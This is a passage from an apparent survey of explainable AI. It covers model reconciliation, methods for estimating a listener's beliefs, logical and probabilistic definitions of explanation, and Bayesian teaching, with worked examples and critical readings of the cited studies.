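Asking shortened the explanations by less than one correction on average, and the robot asked roughly two questions for every correction it avoided. If a question takes as much of the listener's attention as a correction, asking shortened the exchange on only 4 of the 30 problems and lengthened it on 19. The discount probably contributed to this, because it favours questions that help only if the listener gives a favourable answer.

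A quicker method guesses the uncertain beliefs, finds an explanation that would work if the guesses were right, and then checks the guesses with the listener. It took about 20 seconds per problem, but its exchanges were longer on average than conformant explanations in all three tasks.

The example question also tells the commander that the path has collapsed. If the commander answers "no", the method records that the commander doesn't know this, which was true only before the robot asked. A more neutral question, such as whether the path is open, would avoid the problem.

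In these tests, the listener's true model was always one of the eight possibilities, and a program answered the questions correctly from that model. The results therefore show how the methods perform under these conditions, but not how often the conditions would hold with a real person.

### Learning from an argument

People reveal more about their beliefs when they argue than when they answer yes or no. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) describes Persona, a program that estimates a person's beliefs from an exchange of arguments. It starts by giving the same probability to every possible combination of true and false statements. Logicians call each combination a possible world. With three basic statements there are eight worlds, each with a probability of 0.125.

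After each argument, the program shifts probability between the worlds that fit the argument and those that don't. Let $P(w)$ be the current probability of world $w$, $P(A)$ the total probability of the worlds in which the argument's premises are true, and $p$ the probability that the person gives the argument. The new probability is

$$P_{\text{new}}(w) = \begin{cases} p \times \dfrac{P(w)}{P(A)} & \text{if the premises are true in } w \\[2ex] (1-p) \times \dfrac{P(w)}{1-P(A)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

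The program gets $p$ by adjusting the confidence that the person reports. Persona draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. It fits two settings to each person: the confidence they report when an argument seems to them as likely to be true as false, and how strongly their reports cluster around that number.

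In the researchers' example, the AI makes an argument whose premises are true in two of the eight worlds, and the person reports a confidence of 0.6. With that person's settings, the program converts this to a probability of 0.67. The probability of each of those two worlds rises to 0.335, and the probability of each of the other six falls to 0.055. The person then replies with a counterargument that has a probability of 0.9 and fits two of those six worlds. The probability of each of these two rises to 0.45, and the probability of each of the AI's two falls to 0.038. After two arguments, the program's estimate clearly shows which worlds the person thinks likely.

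The equal starting probabilities are not entirely neutral, although *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024), which starts from the same assumption, calls them agnostic about the person. An argument whose premises are true in two worlds out of eight starts with a probability of only 0.25, and one that needed more premises would start lower still, before the person had given any sign of doubting it.

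Tang and colleagues tested Persona on data from 184 people who debated with a simulated assistant about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose a reply from three options, and ranked four overall views of the venue. Persona used the earlier rounds to predict the next ranking. Its predictions matched people's rankings significantly better than those of two existing methods in every round.

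The evidence for personalising the program is weaker. In rounds two to four, Persona beat a version that did not adjust for reported confidence, but the difference was not significant in round five. The two versions did about equally well at estimating how strongly people believed particular arguments. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the basic updating rule.

Persona also requires the person and the AI to share a formal vocabulary. Participants chose from prepared replies, and the researchers leave translation from ordinary language to later work. Persona estimates what people believe about a venue, whereas model reconciliation requires an estimate of what they believe about the AI's model. The updating rule would apply to both kinds of belief, but the study tested it only on the first. The researchers also want to use the estimates to generate more persuasive arguments, which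 is a different goal from correcting a mistake.

### Reading the level of detail from a foil

A listener who names a foil presumably thinks it would work. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, use this to estimate how detailed the listener's model is. They assume the listener has a simplified version of the AI's model, which leaves out some facts but contains nothing false.

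Their example is a rover on Mars that returns to its lander before it goes to sample a rock. The operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The rover has a list of facts that the operator may not be taking into account, such as whether the battery is above 25%, 50% or 75% and whether the sample store is full. It then proceeds in four steps:

1. Build simplified models by leaving out different combinations of those facts.
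2. Keep the models in which the operator's foil works, since the operator's own model must be one of them.
3. From these, take the most simplified ones.
4. Find the cheapest set of facts that makes the foil fail in all of them.

The rover doesn't have to work out which model the operator has. Leaving out facts only makes more plans possible, so an explanation that rules out the foil in the simplest models also rules it out in any more detailed one. Here, one fact is enough. The rover can collect a rock only if its battery is above 75%, so it has to recharge at the lander first. The rover doesn't need to mention the store or the other battery levels.

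The wording of the foil can reveal expertise too. In a demonstration, a real Fetch robot puts away groceries but needs a person's help to get a jar of sugar onto a high shelf. A novice asks why the robot doesn't finish the job by itself, and learns that it can't reach the shelf while holding the jar. An expert suggests a low grip on the jar, and learns that the arm would hit the table. Both answers explain the same underlying problem, each at the level of detail used in the question.

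A foil also makes the computation easier, because the AI only has to check that the listener's alternative fails, not that every possible alternative is worse. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that, with foils, deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete, so it is probably easier than the $\Sigma_2^p$-complete version without them. They also offer a shortcut that repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest cost per foil refuted.

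They tested the method on 30 problems in each of five planning tasks. In Rover, a single foil needed an average of 3.6 corrections, while explaining everything the listener might have been missing would have taken about 169. With four foils, an exact search took 204 seconds, while the shortcut took 49 seconds and produced explanations with about 5% higher cost. With one foil, the shortcut was slower than the exact search because its preparation took more time than it saved in searching.

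The method can't explain that the AI rejected a workable foil because it was less efficient, though this is a common reason for preferring one plan to another. Adding detail to the listener's model can show that a foil is impossible, but a foil that works in the AI's own model will still work after every correction.

The assumption that the listener believes nothing false is also strong. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues say that the method can still refute the foil if the listener has false beliefs about the listed facts. They suggest letting people ask about individual steps as well, because such a listener may also think the AI's own plan is impossible. Even when the listener has no false beliefs, a foil is ambiguous evidence of what they know. The operator may know all about the battery but not have worked out that the direct route would drain it. The same answer would probably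 help, but the rover would be wrong about what the operator knew.

### Learning what satisfies people

An AI can also learn directly which statements make its behaviour seem reasonable, without estimating the listener's model. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues tried this in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) with a simulated warehouse robot that carries boxes to a chute. The robot sometimes detours to a station to recharge or to have a fragile box inspected.

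The program starts with a list of messages about the task, such as "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1". Earlier users see some of these messages, watch the robot, and mark each of its moves as understandable or not. From their answers, the program learns to predict whether a new user will understand a move after seeing a given set of messages. It then looks for the set of messages $m$ with the lowest value of

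$$C(m) + \alpha \times \sum_{i} \big(1 - \hat{L}(\text{move}_i, m)\big)$$

$C(m)$ is the cost of giving the messages, $\hat{L}$ is 1 if the program predicts that the user will understand the move and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ sets how much each puzzling move matters.

The researchers recruited 45 people online. After dropping seven who found nothing puzzling before any explanation, they trained a simple decision tree on the other 38 people's answers. It scored 0.935 on average when tested on answers held back from training. This high score is hard to interpret without knowing how often people marked moves as understandable, since always predicting the more common answer might also score well.

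The standard method would tell people both that the box is fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection. The program predicted that the second statement alone would be enough, because people would infer from it that this box must be fragile. A method that edits the listener's model one statement at a time misses this inference because it assumes that people learn only what the AI tells them.

All participants got the same instructions and took a test on them before they began, so they probably had similar beliefs about the robot. The method depends on this similarity because it uses what satisfied earlier users to predict what will satisfy a new one. The researchers suggest sorting users into groups and working out which group a new user belongs to, but they did not test this.

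Ordinary model reconciliation requires every correction to agree with the AI's model. The larger change here is that the program looks for messages that people find satisfying, and nothing in the formula depends on whether they are true. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this and call the resemblance between useful explanations and lies "rather troubling". Chakraborti and colleagues draw the same conclusion in their 2020 survey.

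A designer can restore truthfulness by putting only true messages on the list, as the later book does by taking them from the robot's own model. The AI would then be unable to invent facts, but it would still choose whichever true messages make people stop objecting.

### Asking a language model to find the gap

Language models offer a way to estimate a listener's beliefs from a single question in ordinary language. In the wheelchair-mounted robot arm that Besch and colleagues built, the user asks why the robot can't do something, and the system treats the question as evidence that the user thinks it can. A language model picks out the action and the object, and then compares them with the robot's records in a fixed order:

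1. If the object isn't in the robot's general database, the robot says that it doesn't know the object.
2. If the action is available now, the robot says that it can do it.
3. If the robot hasn't detected the object in the current scene, it says so.
4. If a missing precondition blocks the action, the robot names the precondition. If nothing blocks it, the robot says that nobody has trained it to do this.

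The language model mainly matches the user's words to the robot's labels, as with the "greenish cup". The system stores no separate model of the user, which saves a lot of work but means that the order of the checks determines which gap the user hears about. Someone who asks why the robot can't cut a pineapple would learn that it doesn't recognise pineapples, and could still believe that it can cut other fruit.

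Besch and colleagues wrote 40 test cases and ran each three times, using an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. The system correctly explained every failure to detect an object. It was right 78.8% of the time about missing preconditions, and 78.1% of the time when it suggested how to move the wheelchair to get a better view. A model that was given the camera image and the question but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three.

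Many of the errors about preconditions came from obscure labels. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92.4%, which suggests that the difficulty lay more in reading the robot's records than in interpreting the user.

The scores average the labels given by one of the researchers and by the language model that wrote the explanations, though the two agreed closely. The missing-precondition test had only 11 cases. More importantly, the researchers based the right answers on what they expected the robot to say, and no users took part in these tests. The results therefore show that the system can find a gap between a question and the robot's records, but not that the same gap existed in the user's understanding.

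In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether language models can infer what someone else is thinking. They note that these models often match or beat people at answering questions about what a character in a story believes, but can fail when researchers make simple changes to the story. They instead used games in which a player does well by predicting an opponent, and compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people.

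In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, and a program played the employer, who chose whether to inspect. The program adapted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, but all three improved when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1's score rose from 18.5 points per round to 27.8, which was not significantly different from the human score.

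With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, even though both earned more points than before. A model can evidently behave more successfully towards someone without predicting their choices more accurately, which is a reason not to judge its estimates by results alone.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. GPT-5 reasoned more or fewer steps ahead depending on the opponent, and did better than people. Sohail and colleagues collected these results between August and October 2025, so newer models may well do better.

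Even so, it is easier to learn about someone in these games than from most requests for an explanation. The employee game lasted 150 rounds, and the player saw the opponent's choice after each one, while a robot that has to explain itself may have only one question to learn from.

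## The same idea in logic and in theories of conversation

Model reconciliation also applies outside planning. An AI may have to explain a diagnosis or a timetable to a listener who doubts it because of a false or missing belief. In the logical version, the AI and the listener each have a set of statements, which logicians call a knowledge base. A set entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the statements are true. When the AI's set entails a conclusion and the listener's does not, the AI adds statements to the listener's set or removes statements from it until that set entails the conclusion too.

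Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, state this as follows. Let $K_A$ be the AI's statements, $K_L$ the listener's, and $\varphi$ the conclusion. An explanation consists of additions $E^+$ and retractions $E^-$ such that

$$E^+ \subseteq K_A \qquad E^- \subseteq K_L \qquad (K_L \cup E^+) \setminus E^- \models \varphi$$

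where $\models$ means "entails". In their smallest example, with a robot's battery in place of the original letters, the conclusion is that the robot must recharge.

| AI's statements | Listener's statements |
|---|---|
| The battery is low | The battery is not low |
| If the battery is low, the robot must recharge | If the battery is low, the robot must recharge |
| If the battery is low, a red light comes on | |

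The AI adds "the battery is low" and retracts "the battery is not low". It doesn't need to add the rule about recharging, which the listener already has, or the red light, which is irrelevant. The retraction is essential because, in classical logic, a contradictory set of statements entails every statement. If the listener kept both statements about the battery, they could conclude that the robot must recharge and also that it must not.

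Plans are a special case of this scheme. In *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, three of the same researchers describe each fact and action separately for each time step. If every action costs one unit, a four-step plan is optimal when it reaches the goal and the statements entail that no shorter plan does. An explanation in this form can refer to a particular time step, for example by giving the reason the Fetch robot could move at step three. The smallest such explanation plays the same role as an MCE.

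### Searching with hitting sets

The logical form also allows a different search. Suppose that someone has taken a key from an office, and the AI concludes from five statements that it was Ann. (The example is again the researchers' own, with people in place of letters.)

1. Ann or Ben took the key.
2. If Ben took it, he was in the office.
3. Ben was not in the office.
4. If Ben took it, the alarm rang.
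5. The alarm did not ring.

The listener knows statement 3 and believes that Ben took the key. They see no conflict between the two because they don't know statement 2.

The program first sets aside "Ben took the key", which contradicts the AI's statements. It then looks for groups of statements from which every explanation must include at least one. Statement 1 is a group by itself, because Ann may be innocent if the listener never learns it. Statements 2 and 4 form another group, because nothing rules Ben out if the listener learns neither. Statements 2 and 5 form a third for the same reason. A set that contains at least one member of every group is called a hitting set, and the smallest one here is statements 1 and 2.

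The program finds the groups as it goes along:

1. Choose the smallest set of the AI's statements that hits every group found so far.
2. Add it to the listener's statements and check whether the conclusion could still be false. A SAT solver, which tests whether logical statements can all be true together, does this quickly.
3. If the conclusion can't be false, stop. Otherwise, find a group that the chosen set missed and go back to step 1.

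For the key, the program tries no statements, then statement 1, then statements 1 and 4, and then statements 1 and 2. The third attempt fails because the listener doesn't know that the alarm was silent. Trying every set in order of size could have taken 11 attempts. The program then reports "Ben took the key" as a retraction, because it conflicts with what the listener has just learned. Only the additions count toward the size of the explanation.

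The researchers compared this method with the 2017 planning search on 12 problems from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover, with a limit of 1,500 seconds. They made each listener's model by deleting parts of the AI's model.

| Missing from each action in the listener's model | Size of explanation | 2017 search | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One precondition | 1–4 | 0.4–18 s | 0.05–4 s |
| One effect | 1–3 | 0.2–3 s | 0.05–1 s |
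| One precondition and one effect | 2–6 | 1–141 s | 0.1–125 s |
| Several preconditions and effects | 5–8 | Never finished | 0.2–137 s |
| All preconditions | 5–8 | 130–356 s | 0.2–145 s |

Hitting sets help most when the models are far apart. On one BlocksWorld problem with only moderate damage, the new hitting-set method took 125 seconds, while the old method took 9.5. This fits later tests by Sreedharan and Bercher, in which explanations were short and the hitting-set solver did worse than breadth-first search.

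The method also works on problems unrelated to planning. The researchers took 12 problems from SAT solver competitions and damaged each to four different degrees, and the program explained 46 of the 48 resulting cases within the time limit. One explanation had 708 statements, and the program found it in 92 seconds, which is less time than a person would need to read it.

### When the listener is only partly convinced

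People hold some beliefs more firmly than others, and the AI is unsure what they believe in any case. Vasileiou and colleagues represent both kinds of uncertainty by giving each of the listener's statements a weight. As in the Persona program, the probabilities belong to possible worlds. The probability of a world $w$ is

$$P(w) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_{i \,:\, s_i \text{ true in } w} \text{weight}_i\Big)$$

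where the $s_i$ are the statements and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A world that violates a statement becomes less likely but not impossible.

In their example, again with words in place of letters, a robot makes a detour because a corridor is blocked. The AI's statements are that the corridor is blocked, that a blocked corridor means a detour, and that the building is open. The listener has two beliefs, each with a weight of 2, that the building is open and that an open building has no blocked corridors.

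| Building | Corridor | Total weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Clear | 4 | 0.711 |
| Open | Blocked | 2 | 0.096 |
| Closed | Clear | 2 | 0.096 |
| Closed | Blocked | 2 | 0.096 |

The listener has no view about the detour, so they give it a probability of 0.5. If they accept that the corridor is blocked and that a blocked corridor means a detour, the probability rises to 1. But they give those two statements together a probability of only 0.096, so they will probably reject the explanation. The AI therefore also has to retract the rule about open buildings.

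A probabilistic explanation must pass two tests. The additions must make the conclusion more likely, and treating the retracted statement as false must make the additions more likely. The explanatory gain adds up the two improvements:

$$G = \log_2 \frac{P(\varphi \mid E^+)}{P(\varphi)} + \log_2 \frac{P(E^+ \mid \neg E^-)}{P(E^+)}$$

Here the gain is $\log_2(1/0.5) + \log_2(0.5/0.096)$, or about 3.38. (The paper rounds 0.096 down to 0.09 and gets 3.47.) Most of the gain comes from the retraction, but this is a little misleading because, in this logic, denying that an open building has no blocked corridors means asserting that the building is open and the corridor is blocked. The listener has therefore already learned from the retraction half of what the additions are supposed to convey.

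To choose between explanations, Vasileiou and colleagues add a bonus for the probability of the statements each one adds and another for the probability of the statement it retracts. The first bonus makes sense, since a plausible explanation is easier to accept. The second favours retracting whatever the listener believes most firmly, which is presumably hardest to give up.

The weighted version uses the same search after a filtering step. The program finds up to 200 of the most likely worlds in which the conclusion is true and keeps only the AI's statements that are true in all of them. With a 500-second limit and five degrees of damage to the listener's set, filtering raised the number of planning cases solved from 121 to 132. On scheduling problems, both versions solved 156, but filtering cut the average time by more than a third. On random logic problems, the number solved fell from 129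 to 102 because finding the likely worlds took too long.

All this assumes that the AI already has the listener's weights. The researchers leave the question of how to get them for later.

### Beliefs about beliefs

*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) builds the explainer's estimate of the listener's beliefs into the logic. In its example, Mary explains to her two housemates why the floor is wet. She knows that it rained and that there is a hole in the roof. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain, so she tells him that it rained. Tom knows that it rained but has been away and hasn't heard about the hole, so she tells him about it.

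The researchers write $B_i\beta$ for "person $i$ believes $\beta$" and $[\alpha]_i$ for "after person $i$ revises their beliefs to include $\alpha$". A statement $\alpha$ explains $\beta$ to person $i$ if

$$[\alpha]_i\,(B_i\beta \wedge \neg B_i\bot)$$

where $\bot$ is a contradiction. In words, the listener takes in $\alpha$, comes to believe $\beta$, and ends up with consistent beliefs. Mary chooses an $\alpha$ for which she believes that this formula is true of her listener. She can go wrong in several ways.

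| Mary's mistake about Bob | What she tells him | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She forgets that he knows about the hole | It rained and there is a hole | It works, but he knew half of it |
| She confuses him with Tom | There is a hole | It fails, because he doesn't know that it rained |
| She thinks he already knows that the floor is wet | Nothing | He gets no explanation |

Overestimating what Bob knows makes the explanation fail, while underestimating it only adds a few unnecessary words. An explainer who is unsure should therefore lean towards saying more, as with conformant explanations in planning.

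The notation can also describe a remark that explains something to one person but not to another. If Mary mentions only the rain while both housemates are listening, Bob will work out that the floor is wet, but Tom won't. Shvo and colleagues compare this to parents who talk over a child's head.

The definition is very permissive. Mary could tell Bob that Tom poured water on the floor, and if Bob believed her, this would count as an explanation even if it were false. Shvo and colleagues treat truthfulness as one of several qualities that make an explanation better, and by truthfulness they mean only that the explainer believes what they say. In planning, by contrast, every correction has to agree with the AI's model. The definition would even accept "the floor is wet" as an explanation of why the floor is wet, which Vasileiou and colleagues exclude as uninformative.

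The formulas in this account describe only what people believe. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) argues for a logic that also states what is true, so that it can describe an AI with false or incomplete beliefs. An explanation then answers a "what if" question, such as which other actions or what further knowledge would have achieved the goal. Belle treats the user's knowledge as the truth, so the user corrects the AI.

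### Making a fact less surprising

In the formal version of the wet-floor story, Bob believes that the floor is dry until Mary's explanation convinces him that it is wet. But most people who ask why a floor is wet already accept that it is, and want to understand why. A definition of explanation that requires only acceptance leaves out that understanding.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, describe a theory of explanation that the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1980. In his theory, a fact calls for an explanation if it surprises the listener, meaning that they gave it a low probability before learning it. Explaining the fact means giving the listener information that would have made it less surprising, given what else they knew at the time.

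They adapt one of his examples. Bob sees that his friend Alice has a tan and asks why. She answers that she was in Rome. They give no probabilities, so suppose that, before he saw her, Bob put the chance that she was in Rome at 0.4, the chance that Rome was sunny at 0.5, and the chance that she had been to a tanning salon at 0.25, all independent of one another. She has a tan if she was in Rome and it was sunny, or if she went to a salon. The probability of a tan was therefore

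$$1 - (1 - 0.4 \times 0.5)(1 - 0.25) = 0.4$$

If Bob had known that she was in Rome, the probability would have been $1 - 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.625$. Surprise, commonly measured as $-\log_2$ of the probability, would then have fallen from 1.32 bits to 0.68. The first half of Vasileiou and colleagues' explanatory gain measures this kind of drop.

The same answer would be useless if Bob had different knowledge. If he knew that it had rained in Rome all week, the chance of a tan would be 0.25 with or without her trip. If he already knew about the trip, the chance would have been 0.625 before she spoke.

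But an explanation must do more than reduce surprise. Harding and colleagues repeat a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a cisgender man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knows what the pills do, but doesn't know that cisgender men can't become pregnant, will find the outcome less surprising after hearing about the pills. The pills still don't explain the outcome, because they didn't cause it.

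### Choosing an answer by its effect

Harding and colleagues therefore build causation into the meaning of "because". They combine this meaning with the rational speech act model, a theory from linguistics and psychology in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. The model has three stages.

A literal listener discards every situation in which the message is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. "Because I was in Rome" is true only if being in Rome was a cause of the tan, which also requires sunshine. That leaves two of the five situations that could have produced a tan, and Bob learns that it was sunny even though the message doesn't mention the weather.

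The speaker foresees this and picks the message that will help the listener most. Let $R(a, w)$ be the listener's reward for taking action $a$ in situation $w$, and let $\pi(a \mid m)$ be the probability that a literal listener takes that action after message $m$. The usefulness of the message is

$$U(m, w) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid m)\, R(a, w)$$

and the speaker chooses it with probability

$$P_S(m \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[U(m, w) - \text{cost}(m)]\big)$$

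The cost covers the effort of saying and understanding the message, and $\beta$ is how reliably the speaker picks the best one.

A pragmatic listener, finally, asks why the speaker chose this message. They multiply the earlier probability of each situation by the probability that the speaker would have chosen the message in it:

$$P_L(w \mid m) \propto P(w)\, P_S(m \mid w)$$

Suppose, for example, that Bob is deciding whether to warn Alice about sunbeds. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Alice knows this and has time to mention one cause. Both messages take the same effort, and both friends always choose the best option.

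| Situation | After seeing the tan | Literal reading of "Rome" | Pragmatic reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Rome, sunny, no salon | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| In Rome, sunny, salon | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| In Rome, not sunny, salon | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Not in Rome, sunny there, salon | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |
| Not in Rome, not sunny there, salon | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |

When Bob sees the tan, he thinks Alice more likely than not went to a salon, and he would warn her. If he takes her answer literally, his estimate of that chance drops to 0.25 and he keeps quiet. If he thinks about why she gave that answer, it drops to zero, because she would have told him if she had used a sunbed. Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the listener's reward. If Alice did stay out of the salon, her answer raises Bob's reward from 0 to 1.

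The last inference depends on Bob being right about Alice's motives. If she went to a salon but would rather not talk about it, the same reasoning leaves him certain of something false. The speaker's formula also doesn't require messages to be true. Harding and colleagues assume the speaker knows all the causes and wants only to help.

The model also distinguishes how informative a message is from how useful it is to the listener. In another example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, whose own roof is thatched, thinks it equally likely that such fires require only thatch, only drought, both, or either one. In fact they require both. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each rules out one of the four possibilities, but only the first helps Bob decide whether to replace his roof.

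With the rewards in the paper, a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof without asking anyone, so the choice of answer matters only if he sometimes makes mistakes. If his own $\beta$ is 1 and he hears no answer, he has a 62% chance of replacing the roof. This rises to 73% if he hears "because of the thatch" and takes it literally. "Because of the drought" is true, but it lowers his chance to 58%, which is slightly worse for him than hearing nothing.

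Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants the information for. For this case, Harding and colleagues imagine a game in which the listener must change the outcome by changing one factor, in circumstances drawn at random. Suppose that 10% of houses have thatch and there is a drought 60% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference 60% of the time and changing the weather only 10%, so the speaker should mention the rarer cause, the thatch. If either is enough, the figures are 40% and 90% respectively, and the speaker should mention the more common cause, the drought. Experiments have found that people choose causes this way. The game suggests why people prefer abnormal causes, as Miller's survey reports, and predicts when that preference should reverse.

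This account can explain a case that model reconciliation can't. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. Alice tells him, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that, so by the standards of planning she has corrected nothing. But he can infer that the birthday isn't a reason, because she would have mentioned it if it were.

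Harding and colleagues support their model with worked examples and other people's experiments. They assume that the listener already has every relevant factor in mind and is unsure only about its value or effects, so the model can't yet cover answers that introduce a cause the listener has never thought of.

### Teaching with examples

An explainer can also show examples and let the listener draw the conclusion. Bayesian teaching chooses the examples by simulating how a learner would update their beliefs. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) gives the equations, which come from Shafto and colleagues, for a teacher who uses an example $e$ to teach a concept $c$:

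$$P_{\text{teacher}}(e \mid c) \propto P_{\text{student}}(c \mid e)^{\alpha} \qquad P_{\text{student}}(c \mid e) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(e \mid c)\,P(c)$$

The teacher favours examples that lead the student to the right concept, and the student takes into account that a teacher chose them. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher prefers the best examples. Alice and Bob reason about each other in the same way.

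For example, a teacher shows a student one number from 1 to 8 to convey one of two equally likely concepts, "even" or "multiple of four". A student who thinks the teacher picks any fitting number at random will give "even" a probability of 1/3 on seeing a 4, since there are four even numbers and only two multiples of four. A teacher who wants to convey "even" will prefer 2 or 6, because they are not multiples of four. With $\alpha = 1$, this teacher picks 4 only one time in eight. A student who realises this lowers the probability of "even" after a 4 to 1/5.

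*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) used a one-way version of this to explain an image classifier. Participants saw a picture and guessed which of two labels the classifier had given it. In one trial, the classifier had labeled a picture of a barn "flagpole". A control group of 76 people saw only the picture and the labels. Another 66 also saw saliency maps and four example images, chosen to lead a simulated learner to the classifier's label.

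| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All guesses that matched the classifier | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would. The explanations made them more likely to expect a mistake, which improved their predictions when the classifier was wrong and worsened them when it was right. The overall gain therefore depends on how often the classifier is right, and the researchers used twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If people's accuracy on each kind of answer had stayed the same, the explanations would have lowered the overall score had the classifier been right more than about 64% of the time.

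Most of the benefit seems to have come from the saliency maps. Across all 631 participants, the maps helped people spot errors, but adding examples made no significant difference on average. When the classifier was right, people did better with examples that had helped the simulated learner than with random ones. When it was wrong, the simulation's prediction of how much the examples would help was unrelated to how well people did.

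That failure may have to do with the learner that Yang and colleagues simulated, which was the classifier's own neural network with a different final layer. This learner is a reasonable stand-in for people on pictures that are easy for both, but it doesn't represent people's beliefs about the classifier, which the explanation was supposed to change.

### What each approach tries to achieve

| Approach | The best explanation is the one that |
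|---|---|
| Logic | Makes the listener's statements entail the conclusion with the fewest additions |
| Weighted logic | Makes the conclusion more likely and is itself believable |
| Gärdenfors | Would have made the fact least surprising |
| Speech act model | Most improves the listener's decisions |
| Bayesian teaching | Is most likely to lead a simulated learner to a chosen belief |

These aims can conflict. Suppose Alice got her tan from both the Roman sun and a sunbed, but tells Bob only about Rome. He accepts that she has a tan, as he did before he asked, and the tan no longer surprises him. But he now wrongly believes she hasn't used a sunbed. Measuring his acceptance or surprise would not reveal this mistake. In the speech act model, the mistake counts only if one of Bob's decisions depends on whether she used a sunbed, as the warning does.

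Bayesian teaching comes closest to aiming at accurate belief, but only if the teacher chooses an accurate target. The formula works equally well for a false one. In the experiment, the target was the classifier's answer, right or wrong. When the classifier mistook a barn for a flagpole, a participant who learned to say "flagpole" had an accurate belief about the classifier. But the simulated learner had to label the picture, so it was supposed to conclude that the barn was a flagpole.

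## Explaining a neural network to someone who lacks its concepts

The planning and logic methods assume that the AI's model is a list of statements in words the listener understands. A neural network instead stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, and it reaches a decision by computing more numbers. A program can't tell the listener that moving requires a tucked arm unless it can find that rule in the network, and the rules it finds may depend on concepts that nobody has a word for.

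In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues give two requirements for such an explanation. The model needs a form that people can follow, such as actions with preconditions and costs, and terms that mean something to the listener. They consider the terms the more pressing problem, since a precondition is no help if it refers to something the listener has never heard of. The form is more flexible, and Chakraborti and colleagues point out in their survey that the listener's model could equally be a graph or a logic program.

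### Building a model from the listener's words

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask the listener for concepts and build part of a planning model out of them. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a character climbs through rooms full of traps. The AI plans to go down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and go on to a key, at a total cost of 20. The user suggests two foils. The character could walk left, straight through the skull, or it could attack the skull. (The researchers added the attack to the game for this example.)

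By running the foils in the game, the program can see that walking left fails and that attacking costs too much. It still lacks a reason that the user would understand. For the foil that fails, it looks for one like this:

1. The user names concepts that seem relevant, such as being on a ladder or having a skull on the left, and gives examples of game states with and without each one.
2. The program trains a classifier for each concept, which reports whether the concept is present in a given state. It also adds the opposite of each concept to the list.
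3. It runs the foil up to the action that fails and notes which concepts are absent at that moment. Any of these could be the missing precondition.
4. It wanders at random from states in the plan and the foil to find nearby states where the same action works. If a concept is absent from one of those, the action doesn't need it, and the program crosses it off.
5. It reports a concept that is still on the list.

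Here that concept is "no skull on the left". The user learns that moving left requires this condition and that it does not hold at that point in the game.

The attack works, so the program has to explain its cost instead. For an action $a$ and a set of concepts $K$, it estimates

$$C_{\text{abs}}(K, a) = \min \{\, C(s, a) : \text{every concept in } K \text{ is true in state } s \,\}$$

which is the least that the action can cost when those concepts are present. It then looks for a small set of concepts that makes the foil's total cost higher than the plan's. In this case, one is enough, because attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. The earlier method for Mars rovers could not give this kind of answer. The figure is an estimate, however, because the program may not have sampled the cheapest case.

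A concept that stays on the list isn't necessarily a precondition. It may just be very common. Suppose that a concept is present in a fraction $q$ of all states, and that the program starts by giving it a probability $p$ of being a precondition. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that an irrelevant concept is as common in states where the action works as it is anywhere else. With perfect classifiers and independent samples, after $n$ working states that all contain the concept, the probability becomes

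$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q^{n}}$$

If $p$ is 0.5, then after ten such states a concept present in half of all states reaches a probability of 0.999, but one present in 99% of them reaches only 0.525. For one foil in Montezuma's Revenge, the program gave the right precondition a probability of just 0.511 because the concept was so common. It still chose that precondition because it had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples.

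The program found the right precondition or cost in every test. Its classifiers were more than 99% accurate, and the researchers simplified the calculation by treating the concepts as independent. If some concepts always occurred together, the program could not determine which of them the action needs, however many samples it took.

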